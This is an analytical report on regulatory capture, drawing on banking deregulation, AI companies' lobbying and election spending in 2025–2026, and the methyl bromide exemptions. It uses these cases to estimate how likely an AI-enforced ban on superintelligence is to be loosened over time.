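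The first figure is too large to take literally, given that only 6% of cases were switches. Disclosure reports don't list which legislators a firm lobbied, so every legislator is assigned the same lobbying spending for a given bill, and the 32,390 cases contain at most 47 different amounts. Only ten of the bills reached a recorded vote. For the rest, Igan and Mishra inferred legislators' positions from sponsorship, so a legislator who didn't sponsor a bill against predatory lending counted as favouring deregulation.

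Firms may also spend most on bills that are gaining support anyway. Igan and Mishra think their method reduces this problem but say the evidence is "not definitive" about whether lobbying caused the switches. The journal version, *Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (Igan and Mishra, 2014), reports only that lobbying and switching were "positively associated". Lobbying by consumer groups was also associated with switches towards deregulation, perhaps because some of the bills made it easier to buy a home with a small down payment.

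The study is decent evidence that lobbying and deregulation went together, but it can't say how many votes the money changed.

### The revolving door

People often move between government and the industries it regulates, a pattern known as the *revolving door*. As Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin supported repealing Glass-Steagall. He left office in July 1999 and joined Citigroup that October. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

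Igan and Mishra found that lobbying had a stronger link to switching among legislators who had worked in finance before they took office, but not among those who went into it afterwards. They therefore found no sign that legislators did favours for future employers. Perhaps people who have worked in an industry find its arguments easier to believe.

### Cultural capture

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators can come to share an industry's outlook without anyone paying them or promising them a job. He calls this *cultural capture* and describes three ways it can happen:

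- **Identity.** Regulators trust people they see as being like themselves. In one study, Swiss army officers were more trusting of members of their own platoon than of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random.
- **Status.** People tend to defer to those they admire, even on unrelated subjects. Before the crisis, bankers were rich and glamorous, and several Nobel-winning economists supported their view of markets.
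- **Relationships.** It is harder to disappoint people you meet every week. Banks can send someone to a regulator's office month after month, which consumer groups can rarely afford.

Kwak writes that staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company in 2010. An executive introduced himself to a visitor he thought was from the bureau. The visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you," but he actually worked for the company's main regulator.

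Kwak also describes the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the OCC proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, would apply to them. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won. Kwak does not claim that this proves capture, because OCC officials could honestly have believed that a single set of rules would make credit cheaper.

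The main weakness of the theory of cultural capture is that regulators always have a respectable reason for what they do, and nobody can run an experiment on how they came to believe it. Kwak conceded this in a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), writing that "Regulatory decisions are always overdetermined". According to ProMarket, he also thought by then that cultural capture had become less common.

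Even so, an amendment body has more reason to worry about cultural capture than about bribery. It would need experts to tell it whether a proposed training limit was safe. Many of the most admired AI researchers work for companies that want to build more powerful systems, and members of the body might have studied or worked with them. Members who voted to loosen the ban could be sincere, and an investigator would find no bribes.

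### Dodd-Frank and its first repeal

After the crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act did not restore Glass-Steagall, but its Volcker Rule generally bars banks from trading securities for their own profit. The rule is stricter than the 1933 law in one respect, because it also covers all of a bank's affiliates. The act also created a consumer protection bureau, put every bank with more than $50 billion in assets under strict supervision, and left regulators to write hundreds of detailed rules.

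Reform groups had campaigned hard for the act, but they were much less visible once the work moved to the agencies. The head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, said in early 2011 that the agency had held 475 meetings in five months. More than 90% were probably with large financial institutions or other corporations.

One provision required banks with insured deposits to move some of their riskier swaps business into separate companies, so that taxpayers would not have to cover its losses. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or the price of oil. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to undo most of this requirement. Two key paragraphs matched the bank's draft almost word for word.

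The House passed the bill that October, 292 to 122, but the Senate never voted on it. In December 2014 congressional leaders put nearly identical text into a $1.1 trillion spending bill that the government needed to stay open. The House passed the spending bill 219 to 206. Legislators who objected to the swaps text could stop it only by risking a shutdown. A supermajority rule gives little protection if builders can attach a loosening of the ban to something that most members urgently need.

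The draft shows that Citigroup wrote much of the repeal, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. But the repeal was not necessarily wrong, as Bernanke had doubted that moving swaps from one part of a banking group to another made the whole group safer.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for strict bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Inflation alone would have justified a threshold of only about $58 billion. Many people outside the largest banks thought $50 billion was too low, including Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Dodd-Frank Act is named after. Frank had joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015.

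Greg Becker, head of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, was one of the bankers who had asked for the change. In 2015, when SVB had about $40 billion in assets, he told senators that strict rules made little sense for a bank with such a low-risk business. SVB tripled in size in 2020 and 2021 to more than $200 billion, and put much of the new money into long-term bonds.

Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from SVB, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Signature failed two days later. The government protected all deposits at both banks, including amounts far above the $250,000 insurance limit.

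That April, the Fed published a review of its own role, led by Michael Barr, its head of supervision. Barr blamed SVB's managers first, then Fed supervisors, who had been slow to see the bank's problems and to make it fix the ones they saw. He also blamed the loosening of the rules. The 2018 law had let the Fed keep strict rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but the Fed relaxed many of them in 2019. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, who had been in charge during those years, rejected this account.

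Barr was not neutral either, since he had helped design the Dodd-Frank Act. A later outside review put more weight on organisation, finding that dividing authority between the Fed's Board in Washington and its regional banks had weakened supervision, according to 证券时报's *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026).

Stricter rules might not have saved SVB. Barr's review estimated that under the older rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed at the end of 2022. Fixing that shortfall would have forced the bank to act sooner, but would not have covered the withdrawals of March 9. The change in supervisors' attitude may have mattered more, because they already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. The 2018 law was therefore one of several contributing causes.

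### Easing again

In July 2023 regulators proposed that large banks hold considerably more *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks lobbied hard against the plan, arguing that it would make loans more expensive, and regulators never adopted it.

Regulators have since loosened capital rules. In November 2025 they relaxed a requirement that applies to the largest banks regardless of how risky their assets are. In March 2026 they replaced the 2023 plan with a milder one, which the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomes. According to 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), the new plan would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 5%, while an earlier version might have raised them by 20%. The Fed's Board is due to vote on the final rules on December 10, according to Gayed's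 *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

The Fed also changed its stress test, an annual estimate of what large banks would lose in a severe recession. Banks' requirements will now depend on the average of two years' results, and the public can comment on the test's models and scenarios each year. The Board approved the changes by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) says they improve transparency and accountability. But a bank that can study the models in advance may learn how to look safer than it is.

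Some of the easing is hard to object to. The Fed is working on a way to adjust dollar thresholds for inflation every five years, because a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller banks as prices rise. A fixed limit on training computation instead gets looser with time, so automatic adjustment would work against would-be builders of superintelligence.

### Tightening after crises, loosening in quiet years

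| Years | Conditions | What happened to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Waves of bank failures | Congress separated the two kinds of banking |
| 1987–1999 | Many small banks failed early on, then a long boom | The Fed loosened the separation and Congress repealed it |
| 2010 | Aftermath of the 2008 crisis | Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act |
| 2014–2018 | Steady growth and few failures | Congress repealed most of the swaps provision and raised the supervision threshold |
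| 2023 | SVB and two other large banks failed | Regulators proposed higher capital but never adopted it |
| 2025–2026 | No comparable failures | Regulators eased capital rules and stress tests |

The pattern is fairly clear, although the evidence comes from one country and includes exceptions. The Fed doubled its revenue limit in 1989, even though many small banks were failing. The bank failures of 2023 did not lead to a lasting increase in capital requirements, perhaps because the government protected depositors so quickly that few voters lost anything.

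Peltzman expected regulators to favour producers in a slump, as Congress did when it repealed Prohibition. But the two major tightenings of banking rules came during or just after slumps, because voters blamed the banks for them. An amendment body might therefore loosen a ban on superintelligence in an ordinary recession but tighten it after one that people blamed on AI.

Some rules were also loosened faster than others. Section 20 lasted 54 years before the Fed let bank affiliates into the barred business, while the swaps provision lasted four. The older law was probably protected by memories of the Depression and by an industry that profited from keeping banks out and had money and lawyers. Nobody made much money from the swaps provision or the $50 billion threshold, so they depended for their defence on the public staying interested.

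If a ban on superintelligence worked, there would be no AI disasters to renew that interest. Near misses might renew it, as thalidomide renewed interest in American drug law, but only if people heard about them. Bank regulation has also been able to recover after each failure, but a ban might not if its first failure were irreversible.

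## How do AI companies act on the rules they face now, and do they win?

Banks operated under the Glass-Steagall separation of commercial and investment banking for more than sixty years before Congress repealed it. AI companies face few rules specific to them, so most of their lobbying concerns laws still being drafted. Even so, they are the closest existing comparison to the would-be builders of superintelligence, and some of them would be the same firms.

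### Channels of influence

An early attempt to describe how AI companies influence American policy came from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and asked which channels mattered most. The most common answers were:

- **Agenda-setting** (15 interviews): steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, for example by warning that regulation would hand victory to China.
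- **Advocacy** (13): lobbying, private meetings and dinners.
- **Academic capture** (10): funding researchers or lending them computing power.
- **Information management** (9): withholding facts about AI systems, or publicising only the flattering ones.

Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none, but most did not think it had already captured American AI policy. Interviewees mentioned attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and by raising the amount of computation at which a model counts as advanced. Builders could ask an amendment body for the same two things.

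The counts reflect what the experts thought of, which may differ from what changed a law. None of the people interviewed worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The study is also already dated. Experts named donations as an important channel in only four interviews, and two years later AI campaign groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger catalogue of 27 mechanisms through which companies gain influence, from lobbying to "playing victim". The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Experts on the team had collected 25 that seemed relevant, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the AI Act. Two people coded each article separately and then settled their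 differences. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none.

The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The coding also required a lot of judgment, since the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

Even perfect coding could not show what the companies achieved, because a chief executive's complaint that regulation stifles innovation counts as one instance whether the law passes, fails or gets stricter. Reporters also miss most private meetings, so the least visible methods may be the most undercounted. Carpenter and Moss require a change in policy before they call something capture, but some of the mechanisms, such as ignoring copyright law, need not involve one. Birhane and colleagues say that their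 results do not establish any link between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

Many scholars worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea on 2,664 substantial public comments sent to ten American federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI.

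They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate.

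This is decent evidence against the swamping theory, at least for written comments. It doesn't show that companies lack an information advantage, because a company describing how its own model behaves doesn't need to cite anyone, and outsiders often can't check the description. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure how the comments affected the rules, because many of the proposals have not yet become rules. They cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Companies may know this and so save their best efforts for meetings.

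### Recent wins and losses

Outcomes are a better test than tactics. The companies have had some of each kind since the middle of 2025:

| Date | Decision | Who was pleased |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The US Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws, 99 to 1 | Supporters of state laws |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes to delay parts of the AI Act | Most AI companies |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders federal action against state AI laws | Companies that want one national rule |
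| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China | Nvidia |
| June 2026 | The author of a New York AI safety bill loses a primary election | The industry campaign group that opposed him |
| November 2026 | Many candidates backed by AI campaign groups lose | Groups that want stricter rules |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips | Supporters of tighter export controls |

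### State laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many AI companies and investors wanted something like this, because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. But Congress had no national AI law to replace the state laws, so many uses of AI would have had no rules.

The moratorium's supporters attached it to a bill that the majority badly wanted to pass, the same method that had worked for Citigroup's swaps provision in 2014. But on July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The companies clearly lost, though the vote exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it.

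They lost to well-organised opponents. Forty state attorneys general had signed a letter against the moratorium, and child-safety campaigners had also worked against it. State officials had a concentrated interest in defending their own power to make laws, so the opposition didn't need millions of people to write to their senators about the risks of AI.

An attempt to put similar language into the annual defence bill also failed later that year. On December 11 Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law alone, although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state-level AI regulation. California and New York had both passed laws on the most advanced models by the end of the year, although New York's governor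 insisted on a weaker version before signing.

The dispute was still going in July 2026. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that AI campaign groups were spending money to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them.

### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but four months later it proposed to postpone most of the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, to December 2027. It also proposed to delay the high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products by a year.

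The Commission had a respectable reason for the delay. Companies were supposed to follow detailed technical standards, the bodies writing them were late, and it would be odd to punish a company for missing a standard that did not exist. However, industry has a strong presence on those bodies, and one expert Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that some companies might be slowing the work on purpose. There is no proof of that, but if it happened, those companies would have helped create the problem that justified the delay.

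The proposal largely left alone the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. It was a win for companies that use AI in hiring or medicine, but it did much less for the laboratories that most resemble would-be builders.

### Chips for China

The United States limits exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's military and its AI industry. In April 2025 the government extended the limits to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump directly, and in July the administration reversed the decision. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, provided the government received 25% of the revenue.

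One company that stood to gain a great deal had won over one decision-maker. The government also gained money from loosening the rules, as it did when Congress legalized beer in 1933.

Not all AI laboratories shared Nvidia's interest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for tight controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. A ban on superintelligence might similarly divide chipmakers from laboratories.

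The controls covered the sale of chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). *The Business Times* reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips rented abroad.

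Within a year, the same government loosened the controls for some sales and tightened them for rentals. The tightening is hard to explain if concentrated interests always win. National security agencies and members of Congress have pressed for strict controls for years, and they are organised, well informed and employed to work on such issues.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Two organised sides have spent against each other in election campaigns. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that it began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and says it supports tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the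 company gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it spend none of the money on elections.

Here, one of the builders supplied much of the money for stricter rules, whereas in the earlier contest model a worried philanthropist paid to defend the ban.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June. The spending may have decided the race, though many candidates lose primaries without anyone spending millions against them. Bores told reporters that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

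The industry's side then became more cautious. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it held $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that AI groups had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular data centres and AI had become.

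Spending on safe seats can make a group look more powerful than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, advertised a success rate of about 92%. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Money given to a likely winner may still buy a friendly hearing later, so it works more like lobbying than an attempt to change the election result.

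Crypto and AI groups spent about $250 million, of which crypto accounted for $170 million, leaving roughly $80 million for AI. The side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). That count combines the two industries, but most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported also lost, as did their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

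Public First has an interest in making that claim. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so anyone who had backed Republicans in close races was likely to do badly. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger about data centres helped shape important races. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) is more doubtful, concluding that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

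Spending $80 million on the elections fairly clearly did not get the industry a friendly Congress, but the results don't show that voters will defend safety rules, because many of those voters were worried about electricity bills and jobs.

### Two charges with the same name

Some people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture mean that the companies weaken rules to escape them. Others mean that the largest companies want strict rules because their smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. The second meaning is closer to Stigler's original theory, and Wei and colleagues found that most writers on AI use the term this way.

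Companies accused of weakening rules reply that the rules they oppose are bad. A start-up may struggle to follow dozens of state laws that define AI differently, and a country that slows its own laboratories may help a rival. Birhane and colleagues class such arguments as narratives that companies use to justify capture. An argument can serve that purpose and still be correct, so someone has to check these arguments case by case.

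Amodei has faced the second charge for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he called for slower progress in AI capabilities and acknowledged that his support for regulation had brought accusations of capture before. A sequel on November 30 outlined possible legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and evaluators placed inside the laboratories. The government could block training or release, and companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

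In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argues that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a laboratory with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would owe twice its revenue. Sacks worries especially about the many companies that adapt small models for business customers.

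Critics with very different politics share some of his suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already leading the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that heavier regulation would entrench the company.

Amodei had answered the general charge in August, before he published either essay. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", as Fortune (2026) reports, and that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content. Lawfare also notes that he has repeatedly insisted that rules should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier.

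That is a good answer if the law applies only to the largest developers. A company that can pay $1 billion for a training run can pay $20 million for audits, and a company that customises small models would be exempt. One expert in the 2024 interviews said that worries about barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps almost everyone out. But the threshold may not stay where Amodei would set it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. If legislators extended the rules to those models, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

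A former congressional staffer, also interviewed in 2024, described a subtler advantage. A large company may ask the government to require what it already does, so that the law costs it nothing and forces its competitors to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a section on steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. An honest company would do the same, since it would look foolish demanding rules it did not follow.

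The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. If it applied only to models well ahead of the rest, it would mostly delay the leader, which is probably Anthropic at the moment, but if every laboratory had to wait equally long after each model, the leader would keep its lead. Anthropic's rivals would therefore care a great deal about the exact wording.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rather make companies pay for harm after it happens, through product liability. Liability works well for faulty cars, but it would do little to deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for, or one that destroyed the courts.

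The charge against Amodei is premature by Carpenter and Moss's tests, because policy has not changed. The laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on September 29, but eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. If the largest companies had captured Washington to tighten the rules, there would presumably be stricter rules by now. The charge of loosening is better supported, because Nvidia got its sales and European companies got most of the delay they asked the Commission for.

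The same people can be involved in both kinds of lobbying. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may outgrow human understanding. Brockman, OpenAI's president, also helped fund the launch of Leading the Future. His positions may be consistent if he wants strict global limits on superintelligence and light rules for everything else. But Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, so an amendment body should pay more attention to what companies fund than to what their leaders write.

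### From stopping new rules to ending an old one

AI companies did best when they had to persuade a president or the Commission, and worst in open votes where organised groups opposed them. That fits what happened with reactors and banks. But the pattern comes from only a handful of cases, and the remote-access rule for chips is an exception, because a government department tightened it without waiting for Congress.

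None of these cases involved a ban that was already in force. Congress struggles to pass laws, so a company that wants no federal AI law now usually gets that outcome by default. Under an AI-enforced ban, the same difficulty would help keep the ban in place, because the builders would have to win a vote to change it. Their success at preventing laws is therefore poor evidence that they could repeal one.

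Other changes would help the builders. Anthropic can more easily support slower progress while it is still allowed to build, and Amodei opposes a general pause. If a ban stopped its most ambitious work, Anthropic might become a would-be builder, and the safety groups would lose one of their richest donors. Voters might also lose interest. Many turned against AI because of data centres near their homes, and an effective ban would reduce the number of new ones.

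## Is loosening bound to win if a ban lasts long enough?

Builders might eventually get an AI-enforced ban loosened even if the amendment body is hard to persuade. The guardian could enforce the ban for centuries, and the builders could ask for a loosening every year and would need to win only once. If each attempt has some chance of success, however small, enough attempts seem to make success almost certain.

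This argument assumes that the builders' yearly chance of loosening the ban stays high enough for the small chances to add up, and that one loosening is enough to do the damage.

### How small chances add up

A ban's *hazard* is the chance that the amendment body loosens it in a given year if it is still in force. If the hazard is *h*₁ in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the chance that the ban survives *n* years is

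(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ)

When the hazards are small, this is roughly *e* to the power of minus their sum. If the sum keeps growing without limit, the ban will eventually fall. If it levels off, the ban may last forever. The hazards in this table are invented:

| Hazard | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1% and rises by 2% of itself each year | 4% | 0% | 0% |
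| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, takes a century to halve and two more to halve again | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by 2% of itself each year, but never below 0.1% | 65% | 43% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by 2% of itself each year, with no lower limit | 65% | 61% | 61% |

In the last row the hazards add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, and *e* to the power of −0.5 is about 61%. In the third row the hazard also falls every year, but too slowly for the sum to level off, so the ban is still certain to be loosened eventually. The inevitability argument therefore holds unless the hazard falls fast enough for the sum to level off.

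Five past rules offer a check on the 1% starting point. Prohibition, section 20 of Glass-Steagall, the Dodd-Frank swaps provision, the ban on overland supersonic flight and the whaling moratorium have together spent about 165 years in force without a major loosening. Three of the five were then loosened, a rate of a little under 2% a year. This is a very rough guide, since these rules are well known partly because somebody attacked them, and none was enforced by an AI.

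Nobody would know a new ban's hazard in advance, and this uncertainty somewhat raises its chance of lasting a long time. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year and never changes. The ban then has a 52% chance of lasting a century, compared with 35% if the hazard were known to be the average of the two, about 1%. A ban that did last a century would have an 87% chance of being the durable kind. Old bans can therefore look safer than new ones even if no ban ever gets safer, because most of the fragile ones have already ended.

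Whether loosening is bound to win depends heavily on how long the ban must last. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it feasible for an AI-run institution to last a million years. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, the risk of its ending would have to average less than about one in 1.4 million a year. No human committee has a record that could justify confidence in a risk that low, so over that period the inevitability argument is probably right about any ban that people can amend. The argument is much weaker over a century or two.

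### If a loosened ban can be restored

The calculation so far treats the first loosening as the end. But legislators sometimes restore a rule, as they did with bank regulation after crises. If an amendment body loosens an intact ban with a chance of 1% a year and restores a loosened one with a chance of 5%, then in the long run the ban is in force for

5 ÷ (1 + 5) ≈ 83%

of the time. It lasts 100 years on average, lapses for 20, and then returns.

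That would be a respectable record for a rule about bank capital, but it is much less reassuring if one lapse can do irreversible harm. Suppose that each year of a lapse also brings a 5% chance that someone builds an unsafe superintelligence. Restoring the ban and building the superintelligence are then equally likely to happen first, so about half of all lapses end in disaster.

Loosenings also differ in size. An exemption for a narrow medical system would leave nearly all of the ban intact, so the builders could win many such exemptions and still be barred from building the dangerous technology. The relevant hazard is the chance of a loosening big enough to permit that technology. Small loosenings can add up to one that big, though, as the Federal Reserve's loosenings of Glass-Steagall did.

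### What could raise the hazard?

The most obvious danger is that the prize keeps growing, but this raises the hazard only if the prize grows faster than the defenders' stake. If world income rises by 2% a year, the value of a technology that would multiply it rises at about the same rate, and a hazard that grew at that rate would follow the first row of the table. But people would also have more to lose. In the lottery model of lobbying, the builders' chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two sides' largest stakes, so doubling both would leave it unchanged.

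Technical progress is probably a bigger threat. As algorithms improve, builders need less loosening to reach superintelligence, so an exemption that was harmless in the ban's first decade might be enough in its fifth.

People may also forget why they wanted the ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest if the expected harm from losing control of it exceeds the benefit of getting it before a rival. According to the paper, governments increasingly believe that this expected harm is large. It also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

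That is encouraging for anyone who wants to start a ban. But if the case for a ban depends on how much harm governments *believe* is at stake, it could weaken during the quiet decades that a successful ban would produce.

If an AI guardian held every country to the ban, no rival could gain by ignoring it, so one common objection to a moratorium would lose its force. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports this objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Under a guardian, governments would still have a reason to seek exemptions for themselves.

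### What could lower it?

A banned industry can break up as its engineers find other work, its investors write off their losses, and its chips become obsolete within about ten years. After that, fewer people have both the motive and the skill to campaign against the ban. This is one reason the whaling moratorium now faces only a small industry. The builders of superintelligence would probably disperse less completely, because many of them could keep selling weaker AI that the ban permitted and retain their lobbyists.

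The amendment body's membership might also change less over time. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the world's values could become stable by default once people have invented every major technology and no longer die of old age. But a ban on superintelligence might postpone both, in which case the body would keep gaining members who had no part in the original decision.

Organised opponents of loosening can also keep a restriction in place for decades. American farmers have pressed for freer trade with Cuba since the early 1990s. When political scientists studied the issue in the 2000s, the farmers' allies were introducing a bill in every Congress, and none had come close to passing. Cuban Americans opposed to the Castro government were concentrated in Florida, a state that could decide presidential elections, so neither party wanted to offend them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence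 would be more numerous but much more spread out.

The clearest way to lower the hazard is to give users of a banned product a working substitute. A ban on a farm chemical shows how this can happen even while users lobby hard for exemptions.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers used mainly to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Because it damages the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol, the international treaty on such chemicals, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015.

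Governments could ask for "critical use" exemptions for users without a workable alternative. A committee of experts assessed each request, and the treaty's members decided how much to allow. Most exemptions lasted one year, after which the government had to apply again.

American growers and chemical companies tried to widen this narrow exception. In 2003 the Bush administration proposed exemptions covering more than 60% of the country's use, according to *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* by NRDC, an environmental group that was campaigning against them. *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* says the United States eventually got an exemption for 2005 equal to 37% of its 1991 level. The treaty's limit for the previous two years had been 30%, so the first year of the ban was in one sense looser than the year before.

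If the builders' first big exemption always led to more, the amounts should have grown from there. They shrank almost every year instead, as the tonnages in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) show:

| Year of use | Developed countries asked for (tonnes) | Members approved (tonnes) | United States' share of the approved amount (tonnes) |
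|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 6,749 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 562 |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 377 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |
| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |

The approved amount of methyl bromide fell by an average of 35% a year. Approvals for developing countries fell similarly after their own deadline, from 388 tonnes in 2016 to 19 in 2023. The last exemption went to strawberry nurseries in Canada, which promised not to request one for 2026, according to *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol. Canada cancelled that use of the chemical in June 2025, as *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reports.

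### Why the exemptions shrank

The growers did get favourable treatment at first. The treaty's rules allowed exemptions only if existing stocks could not meet the need. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the US exemption for the following year. The companies might not have sold their private stocks to the growers who wanted them, but it is hard to believe the growers needed so much new production.

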